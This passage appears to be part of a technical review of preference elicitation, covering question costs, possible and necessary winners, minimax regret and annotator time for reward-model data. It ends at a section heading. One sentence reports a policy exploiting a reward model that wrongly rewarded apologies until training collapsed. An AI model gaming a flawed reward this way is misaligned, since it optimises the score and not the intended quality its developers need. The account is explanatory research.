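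Every strategy did worst on elections that were close to uniform or antagonistic. Zimet and colleagues suggest that these elections may be inherently hard, or that their strategies may be too limited. The target is also a problem, because in a perfectly uniform or antagonistic election all alternatives have the same Borda total, so the "correct" committee depends on how ties are broken. Close to these extremes, a strategy can miss the target committee and still elect one with nearly as many Borda points.

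### What a budget of 130,000 buys

Splitting with equal spending reached perfect accuracy at a budget of about 130,000. We can check whether that is a saving by working out the budget that complete rankings would need.

Under function (4), an even split of *m* alternatives costs 2*m*, so the first split of 100 alternatives costs 200. The second round splits two sets of 50 at 100 each, and the third splits four sets of 25 at 50 each, so both rounds also cost 200. Splitting continues until every alternative is in its own set, which takes 99 splits and costs about 1,340 per voter, or about 134,000 for 100 voters. Perfect accuracy therefore cost nearly as much as eliciting every voter's full preferences.

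This is expected with random rankings. Each alternative's Borda total averages 4,950, and the two alternatives on either side of the committee's cut-off typically differ by only about 7 points. If the questioner knew every ranking except for the order within neighbouring pairs, each voter's score for an alternative would be off by half a point. Across 100 voters, these errors would typically add up to about 5 points, which could easily put the wrong alternative on the committee.

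Zimet and colleagues conclude that splits can produce high-quality committees at a fraction of the cost of collecting full preferences. This is plausible for approximately correct committees, but for exactly correct ones it depends on how the full preferences are collected. If the questioner asks each voter for a complete ranking in one question with 100 groups, function (4) gives a cost of 100 × 100 = 10,000 per voter, or a million in total. Compared with that, 130,000 looks like a large saving. But a voter could answer the single question by doing the 99 splits in her head, so it is odd for that question to cost seven times as much as the splits.

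Zimet and colleagues also report that another strategy, next-and-last questions with first come, first served, needed a budget an order of magnitude larger for perfect accuracy. The published formula accounts for only part of that difference. It puts complete rankings by next-and-last questions at about 613,000, between four and five times the figure for splitting.

### How much of the advantage comes from the prices

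Next-best questions also need 99 answers to rank 100 alternatives, the same number as splits. Yet under function (4) they cost about 7,760 per voter, or 776,000 for 100 voters. Since both methods ask the same number of questions and end with the same ranking, the difference comes entirely from the prices. Applying all five functions to the same task gives these costs per voter (function (5) uses logarithms to base 2):

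| Cost function | Splits | Next-best | Last | Next and last | One full-ranking question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | 672 | 5,049 | 5,049 | 2,550 | 100 |
| (2) | 336 | 99 | 4,950 | 2,500 | 99 |
| (3) | 336 | 99 | 4,950 | 4,999 | 9,801 |
| (4) | 1,344 | 7,763 | 7,763 | 6,135 | 10,000 |
| (5) | 672 | 5,049 | 5,049 | 4,040 | 664 |

Under functions (2) and (3), next-best questions instead cost less than a third as much as splits. Asking for the whole ranking at once has the lowest or joint lowest cost under (1), (2) and (5). The simulations used only functions (4) and (5), under which splits cost much less than next-best questions.

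This is because functions (1), (4) and (5) depend heavily on the size of the set in each question. Halving shrinks the sets quickly, while next-best questions remove one alternative at a time, so the total includes the effort of considering 100 alternatives, then 99, then 98. That total is reasonable if the voter starts from scratch each time. Finding the best of *m* alternatives takes *m* − 1 comparisons, and finding the better half of a large set takes about 1.5*m* on average with the best-known methods, so the values of 152 and 200 under function (4) are roughly in proportion.

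A voter who remembers her earlier comparisons needs fewer new ones, though. Suppose she finds her favourite of 100 alternatives by a knockout tournament, which takes 99 comparisons. Her second choice must have lost directly to the favourite, and at most seven alternatives did, so she needs at most six more comparisons to find it. Function (4) still assigns the second question a cost of about 150.

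### What splits gain when the budget is small

When the budget is too small for complete rankings, splits do have an advantage that doesn't depend on the price list. A voter's answers fix which positions each group covers, so one can calculate exactly how far the averaged scores are from her true Borda scores. The table gives the average squared error as a share of what it was before the first question, with costs under function (4):

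| Questions per voter | Splits: cost | Splits: error left | Next-best: cost | Next-best: error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 25% | 152 | 97% |
| 3 | 400 | 6% | 451 | 91% |
| 7 | 600 | 2% | 1,032 | 80% |
| 99 | 1,344 | 0% | 7,763 | 0% |

The first split removes three quarters of the error because it changes every alternative's score. A next-best question fixes the score of one alternative and barely changes the other 99. A voter would have to name her top 37 alternatives, one after another, to reduce the error as much as the first split does.

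Splits are therefore far more informative per question. It is less clear whether they are also more informative per minute, because the voter must pick out 50 alternatives for the single split and 37 for the 37 questions. Function (2) counts these picks, so its value is 50 for the split and 37 for the questions.

The size of the committee may also help splits. With 50 places for 100 alternatives, each voter picks her ideal committee in the first split. If there were only one winner, much of what she said about the lower half would probably be irrelevant, while next-best questions would at least start at the top of the ranking. Zimet and colleagues say that their results may depend on the committee size and the voting rule.

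The sets are much smaller for reward models. With eight responses, a full ranking under function (4) costs 48 by splits, 63 by next-best questions, and 64 by a single full-ranking question. Next-best questions therefore cost about 1.3 times as much as splits, compared with almost six times as much at 100 alternatives. Stopping after the first three splits settles 24 of the 28 pairs at a cost of 32, a third less than the full set of splits. Under functions (2) and (3), however, the full ranking costs 12 by splits and only 7 by next-best questions.

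### Pricing how close the alternatives are

All five functions depend only on the number of alternatives and the sizes of the groups, so they assign the same effort to splitting eight very different responses as to splitting eight nearly identical ones. Zimet and colleagues did not test any of the functions on people, and they call for experiments on how much effort these questions take.

In earlier work, Drummond and Boutilier (2014) used the same kind of question but measured the effort of answering it differently. *Preference Elicitation and Interview Minimization in Stable Matchings* studies markets such as the one that assigns junior doctors to hospitals. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Their method uses splits, which they call "halving queries". They estimate the effort of each comparison behind an answer from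 how far apart the two options are in the participant's ranking. With their settings, comparing two neighbours in the ranking counts as about seven times as much effort as comparing two options five or more places apart.

Under function (4), the last questions in a series of splits count as the easiest because each contains only two alternatives. But those two are neighbours in the voter's ranking, so if closeness makes a comparison hard, these questions are among the hardest. Stopping early would then save more effort than function (4) implies.

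Closeness also makes the first split harder. To divide eight responses into a better four and a worse four, an annotator has to separate her fourth choice from her fifth. She may place the other six easily but spend most of her time on those two, or guess. Drummond and Boutilier address this by letting the participant leave a middle group undecided. In their main setup, she can't reliably order options fewer than four places apart, so each answer produces a top group, a bottom group and four uncertain options between them. To rank close options, she has to gather more information, which in the job market means an interview.

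The method is also adaptive. It works out the best matching on current information, finds the people whose unknown preferences could disrupt it most, and asks only about the parts of their rankings that matter. In simulated markets with 300 participants on each side, this took about seven halving queries per person, compared with 299 for a complete ranking by splits. Participants also needed three to ten interviews each on average, with more when they had similar tastes and competed for the same partners.

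## Stopping as soon as the winner is known

A questioner can avoid wasted questions, like the last two in Zimet and colleagues' worked example, by checking after each answer whether anything she still doesn't know could change the result.

### Possible and necessary winners

Suppose three voters are choosing between A, B and C by Borda count, with 2, 1 and 0 points, and each has answered one comparison:

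- Voter 1 prefers A to B.
- Voter 2 prefers B to C.
- Voter 3 prefers A to C.

Each answer leaves three possible rankings for that voter, so 27 complete profiles, called completions of the partial profile, fit what the questioner knows. An alternative is a possible winner if it wins in at least one completion, and a necessary winner if it wins in all of them. All three alternatives are still possible winners. Even C, which lost both of its comparisons, would win with 4 points to A's 3 and B's 2 if the full rankings were C-A-B, B-C-A and A-C-B. There is no necessary winner yet, so the questioner must ask more questions.

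A questioner can't check every completion in a large election, but for some voting rules she doesn't need to. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014), by Xia and Conitzer, gives a fast test for necessary winners that works for every rule that awards points by position, including Borda. It also shows that the problem is coNP-complete for Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head victories, so no known method is fast in all cases. Possible winners are harder to find. *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (2020) gives the full classification for positional rules, and only plurality and veto (where each voter votes against her last choice) have a known fast method. To know when to stop, the questioner only needs the test for necessary winners.

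### The worst case

How many answers might she need? The communication complexity of a voting rule is the number of bits that voters must send in the worst case, under the best possible procedure. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, worked this out for most of the well-known rules. For *n* voters and *m* alternatives, the totals grow like this:

| Rule | How the winner emerges | Bits grow like |
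|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | *n* log *m* |
| Instant runoff | Repeated removal of the alternative with the fewest first places | *n* (log *m*)² |
| Bucklin | First to be in a majority's top *k*, as *k* rises | *nm* |
| Borda, Copeland | Points by position, or head-to-head victories | *nm* log *m* |

The amount of communication in the last row grows as fast as the amount needed to send every voter's full ranking. For instant runoff, Conitzer and Sandholm gave a procedure in which the questioner asks every voter for a favourite and then, after each elimination, asks only the voters whose favourite was just eliminated for a new one. They couldn't rule out a procedure with a lower growth rate. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) recently settled the table's entry by proving that none exists.

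Proofs of this kind use a fooling set, which is easy to build for Borda. Suppose the voters are paired, and the two voters in each pair have opposite rankings. Each pair then gives every alternative *m* − 1 points, whatever the rankings are, so all the alternatives tie. Suppose also that ties go to A, and that two different elections of this kind produce the same answers throughout. A voter's answers depend only on her own ranking and the questions so far, so an election that mixes voters from the two would also produce those answers, and the questioner would again declare A the winner. But if one voter in a pair comes from the first election and her partner from the second, their rankings may no longer cancel out. Some mixture of this kind always puts another alternative ahead of A, so the questioner would be wrong.

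Every election in the set therefore needs its own sequence of answers. The set contains (*m*!)^(*n*/2) elections, so distinguishing them takes at least half of log₂(*m*!) bits per voter. For 100 alternatives, that is 262 of the 525 bits in a full ranking, while plurality needs only 7.

Accepting a slightly worse winner can reduce the number of bits voters send when there are many alternatives. In *Communication Complexity of Approximating Voting Rules*, Service and Adams (2012) have each voter sort the alternatives into equal groups, much like the ordered partitions that Zimet and colleagues use. With 4/ε groups, the questioner can always find an alternative with at least 1 − ε of the winner's Borda score. The total number of bits then grows like *nm* rather than *nm* log *m*. A 90% guarantee requires 40 groups, or 6 bits per alternative. With 100 alternatives, each voter sends 600 bits,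 more than a full ranking needs. The method saves bits only on much longer lists, such as 1,000 alternatives, where it needs 6,000 bits per voter instead of about 8,500.

### Regret and the adversarial witness

The fooling set consists entirely of ties, but real elections are usually less close. *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2020) presents a method that takes advantage of this. The method also lets the questioner pick a sensible winner at any point, which possible and necessary winners don't.

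Write *s*(*a*, *v*) for the score of alternative *a* in a complete profile *v*, and *C*(*p*) for the completions of the partial profile *p*. The pairwise max regret of choosing *a* when *w* was available is

$$\text{PMR}(a, w) = \max_{v \in C(p)} \big[ s(w, v) - s(a, v) \big]$$

This is the largest amount by which *w* could turn out to beat *a*. The max regret of *a* is its largest pairwise max regret against any alternative, and the minimax regret is the smallest max regret of any alternative. The adversarial witness is the alternative that would come first if an opponent filled in the missing preferences to make the questioner's choice look as bad as possible.

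Because Borda scores add up across voters, the questioner can work out the worst case one voter at a time. Take A as the choice and B as the witness in the election above. Voter 1 prefers A to B, so B can do no better than come directly below A, for a difference of −1. Voter 2 might have the ranking B-C-A, which gives B an advantage of 2. Voter 3 might have B-A-C, which gives B an advantage of 1. The total is 2. The same calculation for every pair gives:

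| Choice | Regret against A | Regret against B | Regret against C | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 5 | – | 6 |

A is the best choice for now, with B as its witness. To choose the next question, Lu and Boutilier use the current solution strategy, which selects the voter and question that could most reduce the witness's advantage. Asking voter 2 to compare A and B could lower her contribution from +2 to −1, a fall of 3, while asking voter 3 the same question could lower hers from +1 to −1, a fall of 2. No answer from voter 1 about C would directly reduce B's advantage. The questioner therefore asks voter 2, whose answer could reduce it most.

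If voter 2 prefers A to B, her ranking must be A-B-C, and A beats B by at least 1 point and C by at least 2 in every completion. This makes A a necessary winner after four answers, without voter 1 having to place C or voter 3 having to place B. Sorting each voter's preferences separately could take nine answers. If voter 2 prefers B instead, A is still the best choice, with a max regret of 2, and the questioner asks voter 3 to make the same comparison.

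With more alternatives, the questioner also needs questions for voters who have already compared the choice *a* with the witness *w*. If a voter prefers *a*, the questioner asks about alternatives that might lie between the two, because each one that does widens *a*'s lead. If the voter prefers *w*, the questioner asks about the same kind of alternative, hoping that it doesn't lie between them. She judges each question by its most favourable answer, so this strategy doesn't guarantee the fewest questions. But she never asks for something that already follows from earlier answers, and she eventually finds an optimal winner if voters answer truthfully.

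The alternative with the lowest max regret may even be one that can't win. Lu and Boutilier give an example with 41 voters and a rule under which each voter approves of her top two alternatives. B has exactly 20 approvals. A and C have 10 each, and each of the 21 remaining voters approves of at least one of them, so A or C must end up with at least 21 and B has already lost. But if the questioner has to choose now, B can fall short of the winner by at most 11 approvals, while A or C could fall short by 21.

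### How much the method saves

Lu and Boutilier tested the strategy with Borda scoring on two sets of real rankings. One has 5,000 people's rankings of 10 kinds of sushi. The other comes from the Dublin North constituency in the 2002 Irish election, which had 12 candidates. They used only the 3,662 ballots that ranked all 12, out of nearly 44,000 cast, which itself suggests how rarely voters volunteer a full ranking. The table gives the average number of comparisons per voter before the questioner could be certain of the winner:

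| Way of choosing questions | Sushi | Irish election |
|---|---|---|
| Current solution strategy | 11.82 | 18.57 |
| Random | 20.63 | 31.22 |
| Most new implied pairs | 20.64 | 31.82 |
| Merge sort, complete rankings | 25 | 33 |

The strategy saved 53% of merge sort's comparisons on the sushi data and 44% on the Irish data. Most of the saving came from asking about the right alternatives, because asking random questions and stopping as soon as the winner was certain saved only about 5% on the Irish data. Choosing the question whose less helpful answer would reveal the most new pairwise preferences was no better than choosing at random.

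A questioner who can accept some risk needs far fewer answers. On the Irish data, 5.82 comparisons per voter reduced minimax regret to 18% of its starting value, while the random questioner needed 24.03. Regret started at 11 points per voter, the gap between first and last place, so the remaining worst case was about 2 points per voter.

The savings depend on some agreement among voters. Lu and Boutilier also used the Mallows model, which scatters voters' rankings around a central one, to simulate elections with 100 voters and 20 alternatives. The strategy needed more questions as the scatter increased, and it needed nearly full rankings when the votes were almost uniformly random.

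These counts also leave out the time voters spend waiting for one another, since each question depends on everyone's earlier answers. Lu and Boutilier's *Vote Elicitation with Probabilistic Preference Models* describes a single-round method in which all voters name their top *k* alternatives at the same time. The questioner picks *k* in advance by checking how often it would have been enough in a sample of similar elections. With 10 alternatives, about 1,150 complete sample elections would let her estimate the success rate for every *k* to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Fewer rounds therefore mean either more questions per voter or a greater chance of a poor winner.

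### Compared with perfect hindsight

Lu and Boutilier's strategy also works with next-best queries, in which a voter names her favourite among the alternatives she hasn't yet named. On the sushi data it needed 3.40 of these queries per voter, compared with 4.18 for asking everyone for their first choice, then everyone for their second, and so on. We can't judge how good 3.40 is from the count alone, because a close election may need many questions however well the questioner chooses them.

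Shah and Yu therefore compare a questioner with someone who knows all the rankings in advance and asks only the questions needed to prove who won. The competitive ratio is the questioner's number of questions divided by this minimum, in the worst-case election. For plurality the ratio is 2, because the questioner may have to ask every voter for a first choice, while someone who knows the rankings can prove the winner by asking just over half of them.

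For Borda, going through everyone's rankings level by level can waste many questions. Suppose there are 101 voters and 20 alternatives. Fifty voters rank A first and B second, and another 50 rank B first and A second. The remaining voter ranks A second from the bottom and B at the bottom. A wins by one point, but the questioner can't know this until she gets near the end of that voter's ranking. If she takes every voter down to that level, she asks 1,919 questions.

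Level-wise pruning fixes this. After each level, the questioner works out the lowest and highest scores each alternative could still get. She rules out any alternative whose highest possible score is below another's lowest, and stops questioning voters who have already named every alternative still in contention. In the example, only A and B are left after two levels, so she can drop the first 100 voters and continue with the last one. That takes 219 questions.

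Shah and Yu prove that the competitive ratio of this method grows no faster than *m*^(2/3). A second algorithm improves the guarantee to √*m*. It first looks for alternatives that could have an average position of 1 or better, then 2, then 4, and so on. Few alternatives can do that well at once, so following each of them until its score is certain or too low takes few queries. The language model GPT-5.6-Sol derived this result from the earlier version of the paper. No algorithm for Borda can have a ratio below 3, and it is not known whether a constant ratio is possible.

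However, the √*m* guarantee is of little use for short lists. With the constant from the proof, the limit is 20√*m* times the minimum. Complete elicitation never takes more than about *m* times the minimum, so the new limit is an improvement only above 400 alternatives.

For rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, Shah and Yu show that the ratio must grow in proportion to *m*. In their construction, W's majority over C depends on two voters who rank W just above C at the bottom of their ballots. Nearly half of the electorate gives the same answers as those two until the second-to-last place, so the questioner has to follow almost every ranking in that group down to that place. With hindsight, one could go straight to the two voters. This difficulty comes from next-best queries, since with comparison queries the questioner could ask each voter in the group to choose between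 W and C.

Level-wise pruning does much better on real elections. Shah and Yu ran it on at least 7,000 real preference profiles for each voting rule. The median ratio was typically close to 2, including for the two Condorcet rules they tried, and didn't clearly rise with the number of alternatives.

### What changes when the goal is a reward model

These methods save questions because a voter's opinion of an alternative that can't win doesn't affect the result. On the sushi data, choosing questions to learn as much as possible about everyone's rankings did no better than choosing them at random. Only the strategy that focused on the likely winner and its closest rival saved many questions. Training a reward model is more like learning everyone's rankings than finding a winner, because the model has to score far more than one response.

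Suppose a single annotator judges eight responses to a prompt, so the winner is her favourite. She can find it with seven comparisons in a knockout tournament, while a complete ranking by merge sort takes at most 17. The seven comparisons determine the order of 12 of the 28 pairs, or about 1.7 pairs per comparison. A full sort that takes 17 comparisons determines all 28, or about 1.6 per comparison. Stopping at the winner therefore reduces the training data almost in proportion to the work.

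A reward model also has to score responses that no annotator has seen. In an election, the alternatives are fixed, and a candidate who can't win can be ignored. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new responses and moves towards whatever scores well. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. Knowing for certain which response to each training prompt was best wouldn't necessarily have prevented the collapse, because the reward model was giving high scores to responses that should have scored low.

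However, one common way to use a reward model is to generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. With 16 responses, the chance that all of them come from the worse half of the language model's outputs is 1 in 65,536, so the order within that half almost never matters, as long as the reward model scores that half below the better one.

The same applies to a policy after a lot of training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive a formula for how errors in a reward model affect the trained policy. They assume that the policy is the exact optimum of the usual objective, with its penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty makes the probability of each response grow exponentially with its score, so the highest scores dominate. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives these rates at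 which the trained policy beats the starting model:

| Error in the reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Order reversed within the worse half | 89.8% |
| Order reversed within the better half | 59.5% |
| Scores of the worst 5% and best 5% exchanged | 52.6% |

The second and third rows support the idea that annotators should spend their effort on good responses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the high-quality responses accurately is enough. This assumes that the worst responses stay at the bottom, as they do when Zhang and colleagues reverse their order. The last row, which isn't one of their cases, shows that giving top scores to a small group of bad responses does more damage than reversing the order of the whole better half. The apologies exposed this kind of error. The reward model therefore doesn't have to order weak responses accurately, but it does have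 to give them low scores.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying the training process. In its simplified setting, a wrong score is usually harmless if it stays below the average score of the policy's responses, because training moves probability away from such responses. The average only rises during training, so a response that starts below it stays below, much as an alternative that drops out of contention in level-wise pruning never returns. Errors in the middle of the range still matter, because a poor response scored between the average and the best can slow training if the policy produces it often.

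They also tested whether this helps to predict which reward models work well. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a proxy for the truth. They changed the usual accuracy measure to ignore mistakes about responses scoring below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the new measure seems to miss much of what makes a reward model useful.

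If the order of the worse half doesn't matter, an annotator with eight responses could pick out the better four and rank only those. This saves choosing among the 24 possible orders of the other four, which account for 4.6 of the 15.3 bits in a full ranking, or 30%. Naming only the favourite would save 12.3 bits, or 80%. A reward model could plausibly be trained with the smaller saving, but probably not with the larger one.

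Even the 30% may be too generous. In an election with no known structure, a voter's preference between two losing alternatives reveals nothing about the winner. A reward model calculates its scores from shared features, so a comparison between two weak answers, one of which gets a fact wrong, can teach it something about accuracy that also applies to strong answers. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on how far such lessons carry over, though with rubrics instead of human comparisons. A rubric here is a list of criteria that one language model writes and another checks. They improved each rubric by having a model look for differences between two responses, and then measured how often the rubric agreed with a judge model:

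| Rubric | Agreement on strong responses | Agreement on weaker responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Improved with one pair of good responses | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Improved with one pair of great responses | 45.8% | 66.7% |

Ties counted as errors, so agreement can fall below 50%. The great pair helped most with strong responses, where the good pair added only about 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 prompts. What is learned from ordinary responses may therefore transfer only weakly to strong ones, which supports concentrating on the top responses.

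A language model rarely produces its best responses early in training, so random samples give annotators few strong pairs to compare. Zhang and colleagues took strong responses from more capable models instead. They trained a conventional Bradley-Terry reward model on 5,000 of these and 5,000 from the language model they were training, but the extra data didn't make the reward model better at guiding the policy.

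## Where an annotator's time and money go

The methods described so far reduce the number of questions, comparisons or bits needed. But annotators are often paid by the hour, and they spend much of their time reading. The money a well-chosen question saves therefore depends on how long the texts are and how often the annotator has to read them.

### From ratings to rankings

Researchers who train language models on human judgments have changed the question format several times, mostly for practical reasons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked people to rate texts from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, but they found it hard to check the quality of annotators' work. Two good annotators often used the scale differently. If most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless annotator could pass the quality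 checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training as annotators adjusted to the model's changing output.

The researchers switched to showing annotators four texts and asking for the best one, so that each reading of the prompt would yield more comparisons. How much this helps depends on the length of the prompt. In their summarization tasks, an article had up to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and a summary up to 75. An annotator therefore reads up to 650 tokens to choose between two summaries and up to 800 to choose among four. At those maximum lengths, the annotator reads 23% more text and compares the chosen summary with three others instead of one. In other tasks, people chose the best continuation of a short passage from a book. The passages had 32 to 64 tokens and the continuations about 24, so going from two options to four adds roughly half to the reading.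 The researchers used about 5,000 answers for each continuation task and 60,000 for each summarization task.

A year later, some of the same researchers collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They cited earlier research favoring comparisons over ratings, but their main concern was quality, because annotators in the 2019 project had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. Annotators now wrote down what they thought the summaries meant before seeing the post, then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. This took thousands of hours. Even 2,000 hours would average almost two minutes per comparison.

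Later projects again collected several comparisons from one reading. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), annotators compared up to three pairs from three summaries of the same passage. Ouyang and colleagues went further and had annotators rank four to nine responses per prompt, which turned 33,207 training prompts into roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. Comparing two responses is still the typical format, according to Liu and colleagues.

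### What one judgment costs

Recent figures vary widely with the task. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives timings for 21 people who each judged 100 items in each of two datasets of conversations with AI models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how fewer than 20 trained annotators worked for nine months on data for reward models. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) reports the pay and expected pace for comparing pieces of code.

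Two studies used much longer or more specialized texts. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) timed people choosing between long answers to difficult questions about a document. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practicing lawyers judge legal work written by Claude Opus 4.6.

| Task | Time per judgment | Cost per judgment | Source |
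|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in a conversation | just under 1 minute | – | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
| Pairs for a reward model | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10 to $0.70 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Two pieces of code | about 2 minutes | €0.44 to €0.88 | *Subjective Code Preferences* |
| Two pieces of code, with a rationale | 10 minutes | €2.50 | *Subjective Code Preferences* |
| Two summaries of a book passage | 4 minutes | – | *Recursively Summarizing Books* |
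| Two long answers about a document | 7 minutes | – | CH-Wang and colleagues |
| Conversations, estimated from an earlier project | – | $1.30 to $1.55 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Legal work | – | about $16 | Yang and colleagues |

The prices for code are hourly pay multiplied by the expected time. The legal figure is the value of the lawyers' time, at $125 or $1,000 an hour depending on how the project recruited them, divided by the number of judgments. Many of the lawyers worked for free. The legal figure also averages comparisons with a slower task, scoring against a list of criteria.

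These prices leave out part of the cost. Ziegler and colleagues mixed in questions with known answers to find careless workers, and threw away those workers' data. They warn that in a short project this checking can easily take more human effort than producing the answers the researchers use. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators, answered the annotators' questions in a chat room, and drew 10 to 20% of each annotator's comparisons from a shared pool to check that they judged consistently with one another. A project that asks half as many questions may still need most of this work.

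Cheaper comparisons also bring only modest gains in accuracy. When Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%. If a new format halved the time per comparison without making the comparisons less informative, the same budget would pay for about twice as many comparisons and raise accuracy by about that much. Alternatively, a project could spend less and keep the same accuracy.

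### Separating reading from judging

*Recursively Summarizing Books* has the most useful timings for estimating what a different format would save. Annotators took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it, so a single comparison took 4 minutes. When they made three comparisons in one sitting, each took about 1.8 minutes, for a total of 5.4 minutes.

Sharing the passage explains most, but not all, of the saving. With only the passage shared, each comparison would take about 2.3 minutes. The paper suggests that annotators also saved time because they had to take in each summary only once. Some answers also follow from others, since three summaries have only six possible rankings.

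We can use these numbers to estimate how long it takes to read a summary and how long it takes to judge a pair after reading both. Call these times *s* and *j*, in minutes. One comparison involves two summaries and one judgment, and the set of three involves three of each:

$$2s + j = 1.5 \qquad\qquad 3s + 3j = 5.4 - 2.5 = 2.9$$

The solution is *s* ≈ 0.53 and *j* ≈ 0.43, or about 32 seconds to read a summary and 26 seconds to judge a pair. The inputs are rounded averages, and small changes in them change the answer a lot. But for summaries of at most 128 tokens, reading one and judging a pair seem to take about the same time, and reading the passage takes far longer than either.

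Once an annotator has read a pair of long texts, asking for more feedback may add little time. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators highlight what they liked and disliked in both answers, tick reasons for each highlight and then choose the better answer. This took 455 seconds, compared with 419 for the choice alone. An average pair received about 10 highlights with almost four reasons each, and 36 seconds hardly seems enough for that. The highlighting probably replaced some of the thinking that annotators would otherwise have done before choosing, and CH-Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation.

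The extra answers were also useful. A language model rewrote the passages that annotators disliked, and CH-Wang and colleagues trained it to prefer the rewritten versions. In human evaluations, it scored 169 Elo points higher than a model trained only on the plain choices, which corresponds to winning about 73% of their comparisons. The experiment used only 277 annotated responses, and the uncertainty is large.

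Other kinds of extra feedback take much longer. The people in *PERSONAJUDGE* took about five minutes to explain a judgment aloud after making it, five times as long as the judgment itself. Asking for a rationale similarly slowed the expected pace in *Subjective Code Preferences*. A person can highlight while reading, but explaining a judgment afterwards is a separate task, so a follow-up question can take a long time even when the reading is already done.

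In a study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers took less than half as long to compare two documents as to score one against a list of criteria. Comparisons also better recovered the order of three quality levels that the researchers had created with different prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91 versus 0.15 for scores, where 1 means a perfect match. These results may depend on the particular criteria the lawyers received.

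Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) tried something closer to set-splitting in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*. They displayed the possible states of simulated robots on a map and let a person label whole regions at once. For the same human time, this produced much better robot controllers than individual comparisons did. But a person can't take in eight essays at a glance, as they can a region of a map. None of these studies timed people dividing a set of responses into better and worse halves, or ranking as many as eight responses.

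### A cost model for eight responses

We can still estimate how much effort such questions would take. Our unit of effort is one judgment between two responses that the annotator has already read, and *r* is the effort of reading one response. We ignore the prompt for now. She reads both responses for every separate pair, but reads each response only once if she ranks or splits all eight together.

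An annotator can fully rank eight items with merge sort in at most 17 judgments. If she only needs to separate the best four from the other four, she can rank two groups of four with at most 5 judgments each, then find how many of the best four come from each group with at most 3 more, for a total of at most 13.

| Format | Questions | Pairs settled | Effort | *r* = 0 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 20 |
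|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate pairs | 4 | 4 | 8*r* + 4 | 4 | 12 | 44 | 164 |
| All 28 pairs, shown separately | 28 | 28 | 56*r* + 28 | 28 | 84 | 308 | 1,148 |
| One full ranking | 1 | 28 | 8*r* + 17 | 17 | 25 | 57 | 177 |
| One four-four split | 1 | 16 | 8*r* + 13 | 13 | 21 | 53 | 173 |

The number of questions is a misleading measure of effort in almost every row. A full ranking takes more effort than four separate pairs at every value of *r*, even though it counts as one question instead of four. Asking about all 28 pairs separately takes 28 times as many questions as the ranking, but only 1.6 times the effort if reading is ignored and 6.5 times when *r* is 20. That ratio can never exceed 7, because the annotator reads 56 texts for the separate pairs and 8 for the ranking.

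Counting comparisons doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the developers run merge sort themselves and send out each of its 17 comparisons as a separate task. The annotators then read 34 responses instead of 8. At *r* = 5 this takes 187 units, over three times as much as a single annotator needs to make the same 17 comparisons in one sitting.

The split has little advantage over the full ranking when reading takes a lot of effort. It saves 4 judgments, which is 24% of the effort at *r* = 0, 7% at *r* = 5 and 2% at *r* = 20. The annotator may be able to split the responses with fewer than 13 judgments, but in the worst case she needs at least 7, and even with 7 the saving at *r* = 20 is only 6%. The developers also lose 12 of the 28 pairs. Pairs aren't all equally useful for training, so this doesn't settle which format is better, but most of what a split saves compared with separate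 pairs comes from reading all the responses together, which the annotator also does for a full ranking.

A long prompt strengthens the case for asking everything at once. With the timings from *Recursively Summarizing Books*, eight summaries of one passage would take roughly:

| Format | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Four separate pairs | 16 |
| All 28 pairs, shown separately | 112 |
| One full ranking | 14 |
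| One four-four split | 12 |

The full ranking now takes less time than four separate pairs and yields seven times as many comparisons, because the annotator reads the passage once for the ranking but four times for the pairs. If she judged the four pairs in a row without rereading the passage, they would take about 8.5 minutes.

This calculation assumes that the annotator can remember eight summaries while she ranks them. That may be realistic for texts of 128 tokens, but probably isn't for eight legal memos. If she had to reread both responses for every judgment, ranking them in one sitting would take as much effort as 17 separate comparisons. The true effort at *r* = 5 is therefore between 57 and 187 units. Reading each text only once would save the most effort when the texts are long, but long texts are also the hardest to remember.

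The model also treats close judgments as no harder than easy ones, as Zimet and colleagues' cost functions do, although both the ranking and the split require some close judgments.

### Voters usually know the candidates already

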